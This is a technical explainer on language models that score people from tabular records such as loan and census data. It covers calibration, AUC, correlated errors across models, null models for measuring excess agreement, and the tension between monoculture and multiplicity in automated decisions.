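# When Language Models Agree on Decisions About People: Shared Bias or Desirable Consistency

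## How language models make predictions about people from tables

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. Because questions and answers are also text, a lender can describe a loan applicant to the model in a few lines, ask whether the person will repay, and act on the reply. An employer can do the same with a job applicant, and a public agency with someone who claims a benefit.

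Suppose five lenders each use a language model from a different company to assess applicants, and all five refuse the same person. The applicant may have a record of missed payments that would lead any competent loan officer to refuse the loan. Or all five models may give worse scores to people from a certain district or of a certain age for no good reason, in which case five refusals are little more evidence against the applicant than one. The refusals look the same in both cases. Which explanation is right depends partly on how a model gets from an applicant's details to a refusal.

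### From a row to a decision

Lenders keep applicants' details in tables, with one row per person and one column per feature, such as age, job, income or past loans. Predicting an outcome for a person from such a row is a tabular task. A language model takes in text, so someone first has to turn the row into text, a step called serialization. *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) introduces folktexts, a software package that does this for US census records. Its prompt begins with the population (survey respondents living in the US in 2018), because a probability of having a high income is meaningful only for a specified population. Short lines then give the person's age, sex, occupation and other features, followed by a multiple-choice question from the census questionnaire about whether the person's income over the past twelve months was (A) below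 $50,000 or (B) above it.

For any text, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The folktexts package reads the probabilities of the letters A and B, so the model does not have to write an answer. If A gets 0.30 and B gets 0.45, with the remaining 0.25 spread over other tokens, the package divides B's probability by the sum of the two: 0.45 / (0.30 + 0.45) = 0.60. Models tend to favour an option for its place in the list, so the package repeats the question with the options swapped. If the second result is 0.52, the average, 0.56, is the person's risk score, the probability that the model assigns to the outcome.

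Some commercial models do not reveal these probabilities, but a user can ask for a written number instead. In *VRLLM* (2026), the Visa researchers Dou, Jain and colleagues had models rate payment records from 1 to 1000. Since September 2026, some products have output only a score. Willison describes the first of these "decision models", TypeSafe's Jev, in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (2026). The user sends a record, such as a description of a customer, and a statement about it, and Jev returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the statement is to be true.

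A lender turns a score into a decision by setting a threshold and refusing applicants who score above it. The best threshold depends on how much the lender earns from a repaid loan and loses on a default. If it earns $1,000 on each repaid loan and loses $9,000 on each default, it breaks even at a default probability of 0.10, since 0.90 × $1,000 = 0.10 × $9,000. It should refuse applicants above that probability and accept those below it.

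The arithmetic works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that among people with a score of 0.10, about 10% default. To measure calibration, researchers usually sort people into ten bins by score and take the gap between the average score and the actual default rate in each bin. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of people in each bin. An error of 0.20 means the scores are off by about twenty percentage points on average.

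Ranking is measured separately from calibration, usually by the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who repays. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Halving every score makes calibrated scores too low but doesn't change the AUC. If everyone instead gets the population's average default rate, the scores are calibrated on average but the AUC is 0.5. Two models can therefore rank all applicants in the same order and still decide differently about many of them, because one model gives higher scores and puts more people above the threshold.

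### The standard test tasks

Lenders and employers rarely publish their files, so researchers use public datasets. Two common tasks use the American Community Survey, a US census survey whose public data cover about 3.2 million people. In the income task, the model predicts from ten features whether a person earns more than $50,000. In the public-coverage task, it predicts whether a low-income person under 65 has public health insurance. In a diabetes task, which uses a yearly US telephone survey about health called the BRFSS, it predicts whether a respondent has the disease. In credit tasks, it predicts whether a borrower will repay, and one widely used dataset contains 1,000 loans from Germany. In recidivism tasks, it predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years, often from records that the news organisation ProPublica collected in Broward County, Florida.

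These datasets are useful stand-ins for real decisions because the rows describe real people, the outcomes are on record, and the features resemble the information on an application form. Most also include age, sex or race, which lets researchers compare groups. But predicting whether someone earns over $50,000 is not the same as deciding whether to give them a loan. The labels, which are the recorded outcomes treated as correct answers, also have limitations. A credit file generally covers only people who got a loan, so it has no outcomes for applicants the bank rejected. A rearrest record depends on where the police make arrests as well as on who commits crimes.

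A language model may also have seen the answers in a public dataset during training. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026), in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*, tested for this with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic. They removed every row of one class from the examples in the prompt and asked the model to classify those rows. A method that learns only from the prompt must score zero on this test, and eight conventional methods did. Claude recovered the original labels almost perfectly on two well-known datasets and to a large extent on two more. Two models that have both memorised a dataset will agree on it for reasons unrelated to how they judge people. It is unclear how common such memorisation is. Grushina, Kuvshinova and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Even Need More Data?*, ran a different memorisation test on 24 established datasets and flagged only two as likely leaks.

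### How well the models predict

The first broad measurements date from 2024, when Cruz and colleagues ran 16 models on the income task zero-shot, meaning without solved examples. Most of the larger ones ranked people better than a simple linear model trained on 1.5 million census rows. The post-trained Llama 3 70B, for example, reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.79 for the linear model and 0.90 for XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees. The language models were less well calibrated than XGBoost, with calibration errors from 0.14 to 0.63, while XGBoost's was close to zero. One small model, the post-trained Gemma 7B, classified only 37% of people correctly at the usual threshold of 0.5. With a better threshold, chosen using 100 labelled rows, the same scores classified 75% correctly.

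Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, tested models on data well beyond the census. They drew up to 1,000 rows from each of 31 datasets in areas such as finance, medicine and social surveys, serialized them with folktexts, and asked four models to predict the outcome. They then made 285 more tasks by hiding a different column and asking the models to predict that. The median AUC was 0.71 for a small Llama model, 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.82 for GPT-4o. Some tasks had AUCs above 0.9 and others were no better than chance, often within the same dataset. The choice of dataset explained only 19% of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's results. A lender who finds that a model predicts missed payments well therefore still knows little about how well it would predict anything else in the same file.

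The calibration errors in that study were again large, with medians of 0.24 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.17 for Llama. A model's scores on a task were often consistently too high or too low, even when it ranked people in roughly the right order. Scores near 0 or 1 were still more reliable than scores in the middle, especially on tasks where the model ranked people well.

The models Ren and colleagues used are now old. Newer ones do better but still trail classifiers trained on the task's own data. Zhang, Ye and Zha (2026), in *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data*, compared seven models on ten standard datasets in October 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, answering without step-by-step reasoning, came first with 62.5 out of 100 on a measure that weights each class equally, while the best conventional classifier, trained on all the labelled rows, scored 80.0. The gap is smaller when few labelled examples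 are available. Grushina and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini with no examples had an AUC of 0.71 to 0.72, compared with 0.73 to 0.75 for a specialised tabular model given 16 labelled examples. But on artificial datasets, the language models soon fell close to chance as complexity grew. A language model that does about as well as a classifier with 16 examples is useful to a lender with no loan records, but a lender with thousands of past loans would do better with a conventional classifier.

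Visa's test is the closest to an industrial setting. Dou and colleagues gave recent general-purpose models 10,000 payment records, one in ten of which belonged to a class that Visa does not disclose. Newer generations of models ranked the records better, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was clearly ahead of earlier models. But at the low rate of false alarms that the business tolerates, they all caught 0% of the positive cases. Visa's production model caught 37.5% on a larger test set, and a small Llama model that Dou and colleagues had trained further on billions of payment records caught about the same share (38.3%). The Llama result suggests that language models can do well at this task and that the general models lack knowledge of payments.

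Garnelo and Czarnecki found that whether a model can make up the shortfall from examples in the prompt depends on the number of columns. They randomly blended each dataset's columns into a chosen number of new ones, keeping most of the information, and gave Claude Opus 4.6 labelled rows to learn from. Conventional methods held steady or improved as the number of columns grew. Claude got worse, and at about 16 columns it did no better on most datasets than always guessing the most common class. This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because the blended columns have no meaning. Zero-shot prediction relies on what a language model has learned about words like "income" and "missed payments".

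### Base and post-trained models

A base model is trained only to predict text. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and behave as they intend, and most customers use the resulting post-trained model. The extra training changes risk scores a great deal. Cruz and colleagues compared the two versions of Llama 3 70B on the income task and found the same AUC, 0.86, for both. The base model's scores sat in the middle of the scale and were on average 0.07 less confident than its accuracy warranted. The post-trained model's scores clustered near 0 and 1 and were on average 0.21 too confident. Ten facts about a person do not determine that person's income, so most scores should lie somewhere in between. A customer who looks only at the output would probably prefer the post-trained model because its scores look more certain, although it is no better at ranking people by how likely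 they are to have a high income.

The two post-trained Gemma models in the same study put practically everyone's income above $50,000. At a threshold of 0.5, they would agree about nearly every person in the United States, but their agreement would provide no information about any of them.

TypeSafe trains Jev so that its probabilities match outcomes. But *TypedBench* (2026) found that even a decision model can be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another, so no single correction works for all its predictions.

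### Why separately built models may resemble each other

Developers train their models on much the same public web text. If that text associates large payments with trouble, every model can pick up the association. Dou and colleagues found possible evidence of this. When they changed only the amount bracket in a payment record, their Llama model's score rose whenever the bracket went up, even though high and low brackets had nearly the same rate of positive cases in its payment data. The three best general-purpose models also gave larger payments higher scores. Dou and colleagues suspect that the pattern came from the original training on text and persisted through the training on payments. If they are right, this is a small example of models agreeing on something that the records do not support.

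Decision models from different developers can share the same base model. Zhang and colleagues note that Clef and Kev-27B, which come from different developers, both started from Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B. Two lenders could buy one each and mistakenly believe that they had independent assessments. Buyers of closed products cannot check for this overlap. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) lists Jev's architecture and training data among the details that TypeSafe does not disclose.

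Post-training adds to the overlap. Developers train on some of the same example conversations, or on text from other companies' models, and they want their models to follow instructions, be careful and not openly discriminate. Evaluation can also make models more alike. Tang and Zheng report that TypeSafe evaluates Jev against the average answer of two frontier models, and a developer who uses such a comparison to guide changes will tend to produce a model that resembles those two.

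Some evidence suggests that the resemblance is real. In the study by Ren and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini and Llama tended to do well and badly on the same tasks, and one model's results accounted for about half of the variation in the other's. XGBoost followed this pattern less closely, which suggests that the cause isn't only that some tasks are easier. But this finding concerns performance on whole tasks, and two models that predict default equally well can still make mistakes about different people. In Visa's results, the Llama model and the production model learned from the same features and performed almost equally well, yet each caught about 8% of all positive cases that the other missed.

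### Use outside the laboratory

All of these figures, including Visa's, come from tests on stored data that did not affect whether anyone got a loan. Dou and colleagues ran the Visa tests outside the live payment system. They also say that prediction from tables still ordinarily relies on hand-built features and tree-based models like XGBoost.

The alternative has become easier to use. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) announced the general release, on 22 October, of a service that answers fixed-choice questions about text, images and structured data. Zhang and colleagues measured its response time on table rows at about a tenth of a second each. It is unclear how many lenders or employers, if any, use it to decide about people. One practical obstacle is that US law requires lenders to give the main reasons for a refusal, and a decision model returns a number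 without reasons. In hiring, the usual input is a CV, which is already text, so results on tables apply only partly.

*How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) reports that some users left the threshold at its default of 0.50 without checking whether it suited the task. At that threshold, a lender who gains $1,000 when a loan is repaid and loses $9,000 when the borrower defaults would accept applicants with a 40% chance of default, losing an average of $3,000 on each.

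## When models agree more than chance would predict

Suppose two models assess the same loan applicants and each judges 80% of them correctly. If their mistakes are independent, both models are right 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both are wrong 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). Because there are only two possible answers, the models also agree when both are wrong, so they agree on 68% of applicants. Two independent models that are each 95% accurate agree on 90.5%. A lender should therefore expect any two good models to agree often, even if their mistakes are unrelated.

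To tell whether two models agree more often than chance would predict, a researcher needs a null model, which is an assumption about how often independent models would agree. Agreement beyond that is excess agreement. The 68% comes from a simple null model in which each model has the same chance of being right about every applicant. In practice, some applicants are harder to judge than others. Suppose half of them are easy cases that both models always get right, and half are hard cases that each model gets right 60% of the time. Each model is still 80% accurate overall, but the two agree on all the easy cases and 52% of the hard ones (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), or 76% in total. Someone using the simple null model would report eight percentage points of excess agreement and a correlation of 0.25 between the models' errors, even though the models answer each case independently.

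A null model can also start from approval rates. Two models that each approve a random 90% of applicants agree on about 82% of them. The choice between approval rates and accuracy matters most for models that give nearly everyone the same decision. If two models approve everyone in a group where half the applicants repay, each is 50% accurate. A null model based on accuracy then predicts 50% agreement, so the observed 100% looks like the largest possible excess. With a null model based on approval rates, the predicted agreement is 100% and there is no excess. The two Gemma models that put practically everyone's income above $50,000 come close to this case.

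### How often wrong answers match

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tried to remove the effect of accuracy by comparing pairs of models only on questions that both got wrong. They used the answers of 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions from HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions, most with ten options, from a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face. On HELM, pairs gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while two models picking at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time. On Hugging Face, the average was 42.3%, against 12.7% for random picks. Nearly every pair matched more often than random picks would. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions they both missed, and Kim and colleagues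 know of no public link between the two.

Their third dataset is closer to a decision about a person. Twenty models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, on a scale from 1 to 10, and Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand. They counted the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these errors correlated at about 0.65. (The same ratings feed their simulation of a hiring market.)

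A regression on pairs of models shows which ones tend to make the same mistakes. On Hugging Face, a shared developer raised the rate of matching errors by 6.6 percentage points, and a shared base architecture raised it by 7.6. On HELM, a shared developer added only about two points, and accuracy mattered much more. Two models of average accuracy from different companies matched on 60% of the cases both got wrong. The predicted rate is 74% when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average. A lender who buys two highly accurate models from rival companies may get less independent errors than one who buys two average models from the same company.

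Random picking is a weak standard of comparison, though, because exam questions often contain one tempting wrong answer. If three quarters of all errors on a four-option question fall on the tempting option and the rest split evenly between the other two, independent models will choose the same wrong answer on 59% of the questions they both miss, almost exactly the HELM figure. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a higher rate of 87% on a legal benchmark and attributes it partly to attractive wrong options. Whatever the cause, shared errors make voting less effective on that benchmark. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on each of 98.4% of the questions. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure ignores differences between wrong answers and between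 easy and hard questions.

### Yes-or-no decisions

The measure also fails completely for loan decisions. When there is only one wrong answer, two models that are both wrong always match, so every pair scores 100%. What does vary is how often both models are wrong about the same case. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied models that judge claims as true or false. For the false claims, they write the rate at which both models wrongly accept one as

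shared error = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The first term is what independent models would produce and the second is the excess.

The formula also applies to applicants who would default. Suppose each of two models wrongly approves 20% of them. If the models' errors were independent, both would approve 4%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models and found an average correlation of 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. They read the verdicts from the models' internal activations, but errors in the written answers correlated to a similar degree. With these correlations, both models would approve 8.2% of the defaulters if they came from different families and 9.8% if they came from the same one. Switching to a model from another family would therefore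 cut the shared mistakes by less than two points, while reducing each model's error rate from 20% to 15% would cut them by three. In their data, the difference between same-family and cross-family pairs was even smaller, 9.8% against 8.9%.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, express excess agreement as a share of the excess that was possible:

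κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A value of 0 means two models agree as often as independent models with their accuracies would, and 1 means they always agree. For the easy and hard applicants above, κ is (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25. On yes/no decisions, κ is the same as an older measure called error consistency. Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, extends it to questions with several wrong answers and to models that report probabilities. Observed agreement is then the chance that the answers would match if each model drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. If one model gives an applicant a 0.9 chance of repaying and another gives 0.7, that chance is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66. Expected agreement is calculated from the average probability that each model puts on the correct answer.

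Probabilities carry more information than decisions, since scores of 0.49 and 0.51 are practically the same but lead to opposite decisions. But CAPA computed from probabilities can be misleading when outcomes are hard to predict. If two identical models give every applicant a 0.5 chance of repaying, their observed and expected agreement are both 0.5, so CAPA is 0 and they look independent. A low CAPA between risk scores therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models are diverse.

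Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models on two sets of hard multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups were more alike, consistent with Kim and colleagues' regression results. The trend was steeper among post-trained models than base models. For example, the base versions of Falcon3 7B and Llama 3.1 8B had a CAPA of 0.04, and the post-trained versions had 0.17. Goel and colleagues suspect that developers train on similar instruction data.

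To check whether question difficulty could explain the trend, they also grouped the questions by how many models got them right. CAPA values were similar in every group, though slightly higher for the hardest questions. This is some evidence that difficulty does not fully explain the trend, but the grouping only partly corrects for difficulty because the null model still treats all the questions within a group as equally hard.

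### Errors that no model could avoid

Models can share errors even when each makes the best possible predictions from the available data. Suppose 100 loan applicants have identical records and 80 of them will repay. The records don't distinguish the 80 from the other 20, so the best possible risk score for each applicant is a 0.20 chance of default. A lender with a threshold of 0.50 approves all 100, and every good model is wrong about the same 20 people. Two models with 80% accuracy and independent errors would both be wrong about only four people on average. Under the accuracy-based null model, this is the strongest possible dependence (κ = 1), yet the example involves no bias against any group, and no model could do better without new information about the applicants.

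The same problem affects a result about forecasts. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of each of 568 events on the forecasting website Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Spiro defined the error as the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. The errors correlated at 0.82, 0.75 and 0.74 for the three pairs of models, an average of 0.77. When Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training, the average rose slightly, to 0.78. Spiro concludes that the models amount to "a single oracle with noise".

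But both errors in a pair are measured against the same outcome. If an event happens, every forecast below 1 is too low, and if it doesn't, every forecast above 0 is too high. The errors are therefore correlated even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the events happen, and two people write down random numbers between 0 and 1 without reading the questions. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and that of the random numbers is 0.083, so the correlation between their errors is 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75, which is nearly the figure Spiro found.

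Even forecasters with some skill can make strongly correlated errors because they are predicting the same outcomes. If two forecasters' predictions average 0.65 for events that happen and 0.35 for events that don't, with a standard deviation of 0.25 around each average, and are otherwise unrelated, their errors correlate at 0.66. Each forecaster's mean squared error is 0.185, about the same as GPT-4o's and Gemini's in Spiro's test. The shared outcomes could therefore account for most of the 0.77 correlation between the two models' errors. Spiro compares that correlation with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the human range comes from earlier research on crowds, not from individuals answering these 568 questions.

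All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence that they share a bias. Spiro also found that, on 179 questions that were open when ChatGPT appeared, human forecasts later moved towards what the language models would have predicted, with a correlation of 0.20. People and models both move towards the truth, and when Spiro controlled for outcomes to account for this, the models' separate influence was no longer statistically significant, although the test had little power to detect a small effect.

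The résumé result of Kim and colleagues has a similar weakness, because each model's error is its rating minus the same human rating. If the human rater was too harsh on one résumé, all 20 models appear too generous. If the rater's mistakes and each model's own mistakes were all independent and varied equally, the models' calculated errors would still correlate at 0.5. It is unclear how much of the measured 0.65 comes from the rater.

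Comparing the forecasts directly avoids the problem. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) does this for five models on 113 questions. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave forecasts close to those of Gemini 3 Pro, while Grok 4 and a model trained specially for forecasting differed more. Excluding Grok 4 lowered the score of the best team of five forecasts that could be assembled by about 1.7 points, on a scale where perfect foresight earns 100. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1. A drawback of this method is that two models' forecasts may be close because both are accurate.

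Language models can misjudge the same quantities in the same direction, and some of this shared error remains after a correction for the true answer. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates of fixed quantities, where luck plays no part. The average error correlation between two models was 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme cases. The correlation stayed between 0.60 and 0.69 after a correction for the tendency of errors to grow or shrink with the size of the true answer. Mistakes in the answer key explained little of it, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others.

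### A null model with difficulty built in

All the null models so far treat every case as equally hard. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, instead use item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse school and aptitude tests. Their null model gives the probability that model j answers item i correctly as

Pr(correct) = Φ(aᵢθⱼ + bᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability and bᵢ is the easiness of the item. The discrimination aᵢ is how strongly ability affects the chance of success on that item. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. With a discrimination of 1, a model of ability 0.5 has an 84% chance on an item with easiness 0.5 and a 16% chance on an item with easiness −1.5. For a model of ability 1, the chances are 93% and 31%. Both models do much worse on the harder item, so their errors cluster there,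 even though their answers to any given item are independent.

Jo and colleagues estimate all these numbers from a table that records which model got which item right. They then calculate a residual for each entry, which is 1 if the model was right or 0 if it was wrong, minus the predicted probability that it would be right. A model that fails an item it had an 84% chance of getting right has a residual of −0.84. They subtract each model's average residual from its residuals and correlate the results for every pair of models across all the items. A positive correlation means that two models tend to succeed and fail together more than ability and difficulty predict.

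In their first experiment, Jo and colleagues applied four null models to the HELM and Hugging Face data: Kim and colleagues' model, Goel and colleagues' model, an item response model that ignores difficulty, and the full item response model. The first three ignore differences between items, and with them both datasets showed widespread excess agreement. With the full model, the excess virtually disappeared on HELM and shrank on Hugging Face, though a clear part remained there. Counting each combination of a question and an answer option as an item, instead of each question, made no significant difference.

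So the same answers from the same HELM models support opposite conclusions. Jo and colleagues argue that measuring excess agreement requires choosing a null model, and that this choice can determine the result. They do not claim that the null model with difficulty is the true one.

### Why a flexible null model can explain anything

A theorem in the paper shows that the problem is more general. For any pattern of right and wrong answers, however strongly the models depend on each other, some null model reproduces it exactly while treating the models as independent given the type of item. With two models, the null model can sort items into four types: those both get right, those both get wrong, those only the first gets right, and those only the second gets right. Within a type, each model's probability of success is 0 or 1, so knowing one model's answer doesn't help predict the other's, and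 the mix of types accounts for all their agreement. For m models, 2ᵐ types are enough.

Nobody would use a null model like that, since the types only relabel the agreement that needed explaining. But researchers can approach it through small steps that look reasonable. They can start with ability alone, add difficulty, then let models have two kinds of ability (mathematics and reading, say), then three, and so on. Jo and colleagues call such a sequence a null ladder. Each step includes the previous null model as a special case, so the best fit cannot get worse. If the fit becomes perfect, the excess correlations fall to zero. On both HELM and Hugging Face, the remaining correlations shrank towards zero as Jo and colleagues increased the number of abilities from 1 to 64.

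A better fit to the data is therefore not a reason to prefer a null model for this purpose, even though statisticians often choose between models by fit. The null model that fits best will tend to make the language models look independent.

### When the models are too much alike

In their second experiment, Jo and colleagues kept the null model that accounts for difficulty and varied the set of models under study. The sets included OpenAI's models alone and 57 models for the census income task. The estimates were least reliable where the models really were alike.

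An extreme case shows why. Suppose ten lenders unknowingly use copies of one model, so that all ten are right about an applicant or all ten are wrong. If the null model is fitted to these ten alone, the applicants they get right will look extremely easy and the ones they get wrong extremely hard. The predicted probabilities are then close to 1 and 0, so the residuals almost vanish, and so does the excess agreement. The fit in the experiment went wrong in this way, because extreme difficulty estimates accounted for agreement that came from the models' dependence on each other. Adding other models that get some of the seemingly impossible applicants right would show that those applicants are not so hard.

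Jo and colleagues prove a related result about how precisely the data determine the abilities and difficulties. They define a heterogeneity index h, which is larger when both the models and the items vary in more directions. Many settings of abilities and difficulties may predict the observed answers almost equally well, but the distance between such settings is at most proportional to 1/√h. Quadrupling h therefore halves this bound. This means the similarity of lenders' models is hardest to measure in a market where all the models are similar, at least from their answers alone.

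### Choosing a null model

Jo and colleagues recommend that researchers first justify their choice of models and items, aiming for variety in both. They should then choose a set of reasonable null models on theoretical grounds, deciding which causes of agreement count as expected and which are part of what they want to measure. If all the null models lead to the same conclusion, it is fairly safe. If they don't, researchers should look for the reason.

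Jo and colleagues follow this advice for their own conflicting results by fitting a null model with two abilities. On HELM, the estimated abilities fell along a single line that closely followed overall accuracy. One ability therefore describes these models well, but that doesn't prove they are independent. If similar training shaped all of them, only a wider range of models could reveal what they have in common. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that had little to do with accuracy or with skill in particular subjects. The clusters more closely matched the models' origins, such as a shared contributor or model family. A null model with two abilities would treat agreement within these clusters as expected, leaving less excess agreement. Jo and colleagues reject it because shared origin is a form of the dependence they are looking for, and they conclude that the Hugging Face models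 show some monoculture.

A separate test supports the same conclusion. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) compared the errors of 24 models with two item response null models, one with and one without discrimination. A modest excess remained under both (p-values of 0.026 and 0.041). It depended on two pairs of sibling models, from the Phi and Llama families. The excess was no longer statistically significant after removing one model from each pair, but removing two other models usually left it in place.

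Even a sensible null model can be miscalculated. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), language models each selected a fifth of the sentences in a document. Two models' selections overlapped by 62.3%, but sentence position accounted for 42.0 points of this, leaving an excess of about 20 points. Two earlier versions of the null model contained errors, and before the correction some pairs of simple, conventional algorithms seemed to agree more than human readers do. In a check of the corrected version, pairs that included a random selector, which cannot share anything with a model, had excess agreement within 0.6 percentage points of zero, as expected.

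For lending, the right null model depends on its purpose. A bank supervisor estimating how many bad loans several lenders will make at once should not adjust for how hard applicants are to judge, because a default that every model failed to predict costs the lenders the same whatever the reason. Someone looking for shared bias does need to remove the errors that no model could avoid, but adjusting for difficulty can remove the bias too, because the item response model estimates an applicant's difficulty only from how many models get that applicant wrong. If every model refuses older people who would have repaid, those people count as hard cases, and the null model treats the shared refusals as expected. Agreement no higher than the null model predicts would then be no evidence that the refusals were fair.

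## How much models agree and differ on decisions about people

Suppose ten people who would all repay a loan apply to the same three lenders, each of which uses a different model. Each model wrongly refuses two people, so each is 80% accurate. If all three models refuse the same two people, those two cannot get a loan from any of the lenders. If no two models refuse the same person, six people get conflicting answers, but everyone gets at least two approvals.

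Both cases have six wrongful refusals in total, but they fall on different numbers of people. In the first case, all three lenders wrongly refuse the same two people, so those two are certain to be refused wherever they apply, and nobody else is at risk. In the second case, six people are each wrongly refused by one of the three lenders, so each has a one-in-three risk when applying to a lender at random.

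In a monoculture, many decision makers use the same model or models similar enough to decide alike. In the extreme form, all the models decide alike. Multiplicity means that several models are about equally accurate but give different answers for the same person. Critics of automated decisions have warned about both, but Gorecki and Hardt (2025), in *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, point out that the two warnings are hard to reconcile, because models that all decide alike cannot also give people conflicting answers.

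### Measuring multiplicity

Researchers usually begin with the models whose accuracy falls within a chosen margin of the best one, a group they call the Rashomon set. If the best model is 80% accurate and the margin is five percentage points, the set contains every available model that is at least 75% accurate. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) traces the name to Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same crime.

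Two standard measures compare the rest of the set with a reference model, usually the best one. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one other model disagrees with the reference model. Discrepancy is the largest share of decisions that would change if a lender replaced the reference model with another model from the set. A third measure, which matters more for monoculture, is the share of people who get an unfavourable decision from every model.

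The table applies these measures to the three lenders. The middle column shows what would happen in a large population if the models' errors were independent.

| | Same errors | Independent errors | No shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of each model | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Ambiguity | 0% | 48% | 60% |
| Discrepancy | 0% | 32% | 40% |
| Refused by all three | 20% | 0.8% | 0% |

Ambiguity and discrepancy compare only the models' predictions, so they do not depend on who would actually repay. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) distinguishes such measures from measures of joint error, which also use the true outcome. Here every refusal is a mistake, but in a real credit file many of the people whom every model refuses would have defaulted. Counting the people wrongly refused by every model requires outcomes that credit files generally lack.

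The measures also respond differently to the number of models. Adding a model can only raise ambiguity, since it is one more chance for someone's decision to change. If each competing model has an independent 5% chance of disagreeing with the reference model about any given person, ambiguity is 40% with ten competitors and 92% with 49, while discrepancy stays near 5%. The share of people refused by every model can only fall as models are added.

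### Fifty language models on six tasks

Gorecki and Hardt tested both warnings on the same 50 language models, including open models with 1 billion to 141 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and leading commercial models. Each model made predictions for six tasks under four variations of the prompt. They applied existing measures of monoculture and multiplicity and added new ones.

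The published *Monoculture and Multiplicity* code compares models using folktexts, a package that turns census records into multiple-choice questions, and data from the BRFSS health survey. The models answer without solved examples, though an option adds ten, balanced between the two outcomes and identical for every person. The analysis keeps only models whose accuracy is within 0.05 of the best. Users can vary four aspects of the prompt: the format of the feature list, the word that connects a feature to its value (such as "is"), how finely the values are described, and the order of the features.

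Gorecki and Hardt found that it was rare for every model to refuse the same person, which counts against the strongest version of the monoculture warning. But the models did resemble each other, so a lender who switches to another model of similar accuracy shouldn't expect an independent prediction. Changing the prompt also made a single model's predictions vary somewhat.

These findings are compatible, because models can share many errors without all making the same one. Suppose that 10% of the applicants who would repay look risky, and that each model refuses these applicants with probability 0.9 and the others who would repay with probability 0.12. Each model then wrongly refuses about 20% of the applicants who would repay. Any two models both refuse 9.4% of them, compared with 3.9% if their errors were independent, but 20 such models unanimously refuse only 1.2%.

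Few people apply to 20 lenders. In this example, someone who applies to three has a 7.4% chance of being refused by all of them, about nine times what it would be if errors were independent. So even when few people are rejected by every model in a large set, it can be fairly common for a person to be rejected by every lender they try.

### How the selection rule shapes the result

With a margin of 0.05, two models that are 80% and 75% accurate can disagree about as few as 5% of people or as many as 45%, because exactly one of them is wrong whenever they give different answers to a yes-or-no question. Reducing the margin to 0.01 would lower the maximum only to 41%. The margin matters mainly because it determines which models are in the set.

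When one outcome is much more common than the other, a model that hardly distinguishes between people can qualify under the rule. If 90% of borrowers repay and the best model is 92% accurate, a model that approves everyone is 90% accurate and qualifies. With that model in the set, the models cannot all refuse the same person, however similar the others are. The published code includes a constant predictor among its baselines, so readers can check how close each task comes to this situation.

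The choice of threshold also affects the results. The code's example commands use 2,000 labelled rows to fit a threshold for each model, which sensibly keeps poor calibration from looking like disagreement. But the most accurate threshold is often not the one a lender would use. If three models give an applicant default-risk scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, all three would approve the loan at a threshold of 0.5. All three would refuse it at 0.10, a threshold that suits a lender who loses far more on a default than it earns on a repaid loan. Exclusion would probably be more common among lenders with such a low threshold than in a test that aims for accuracy.

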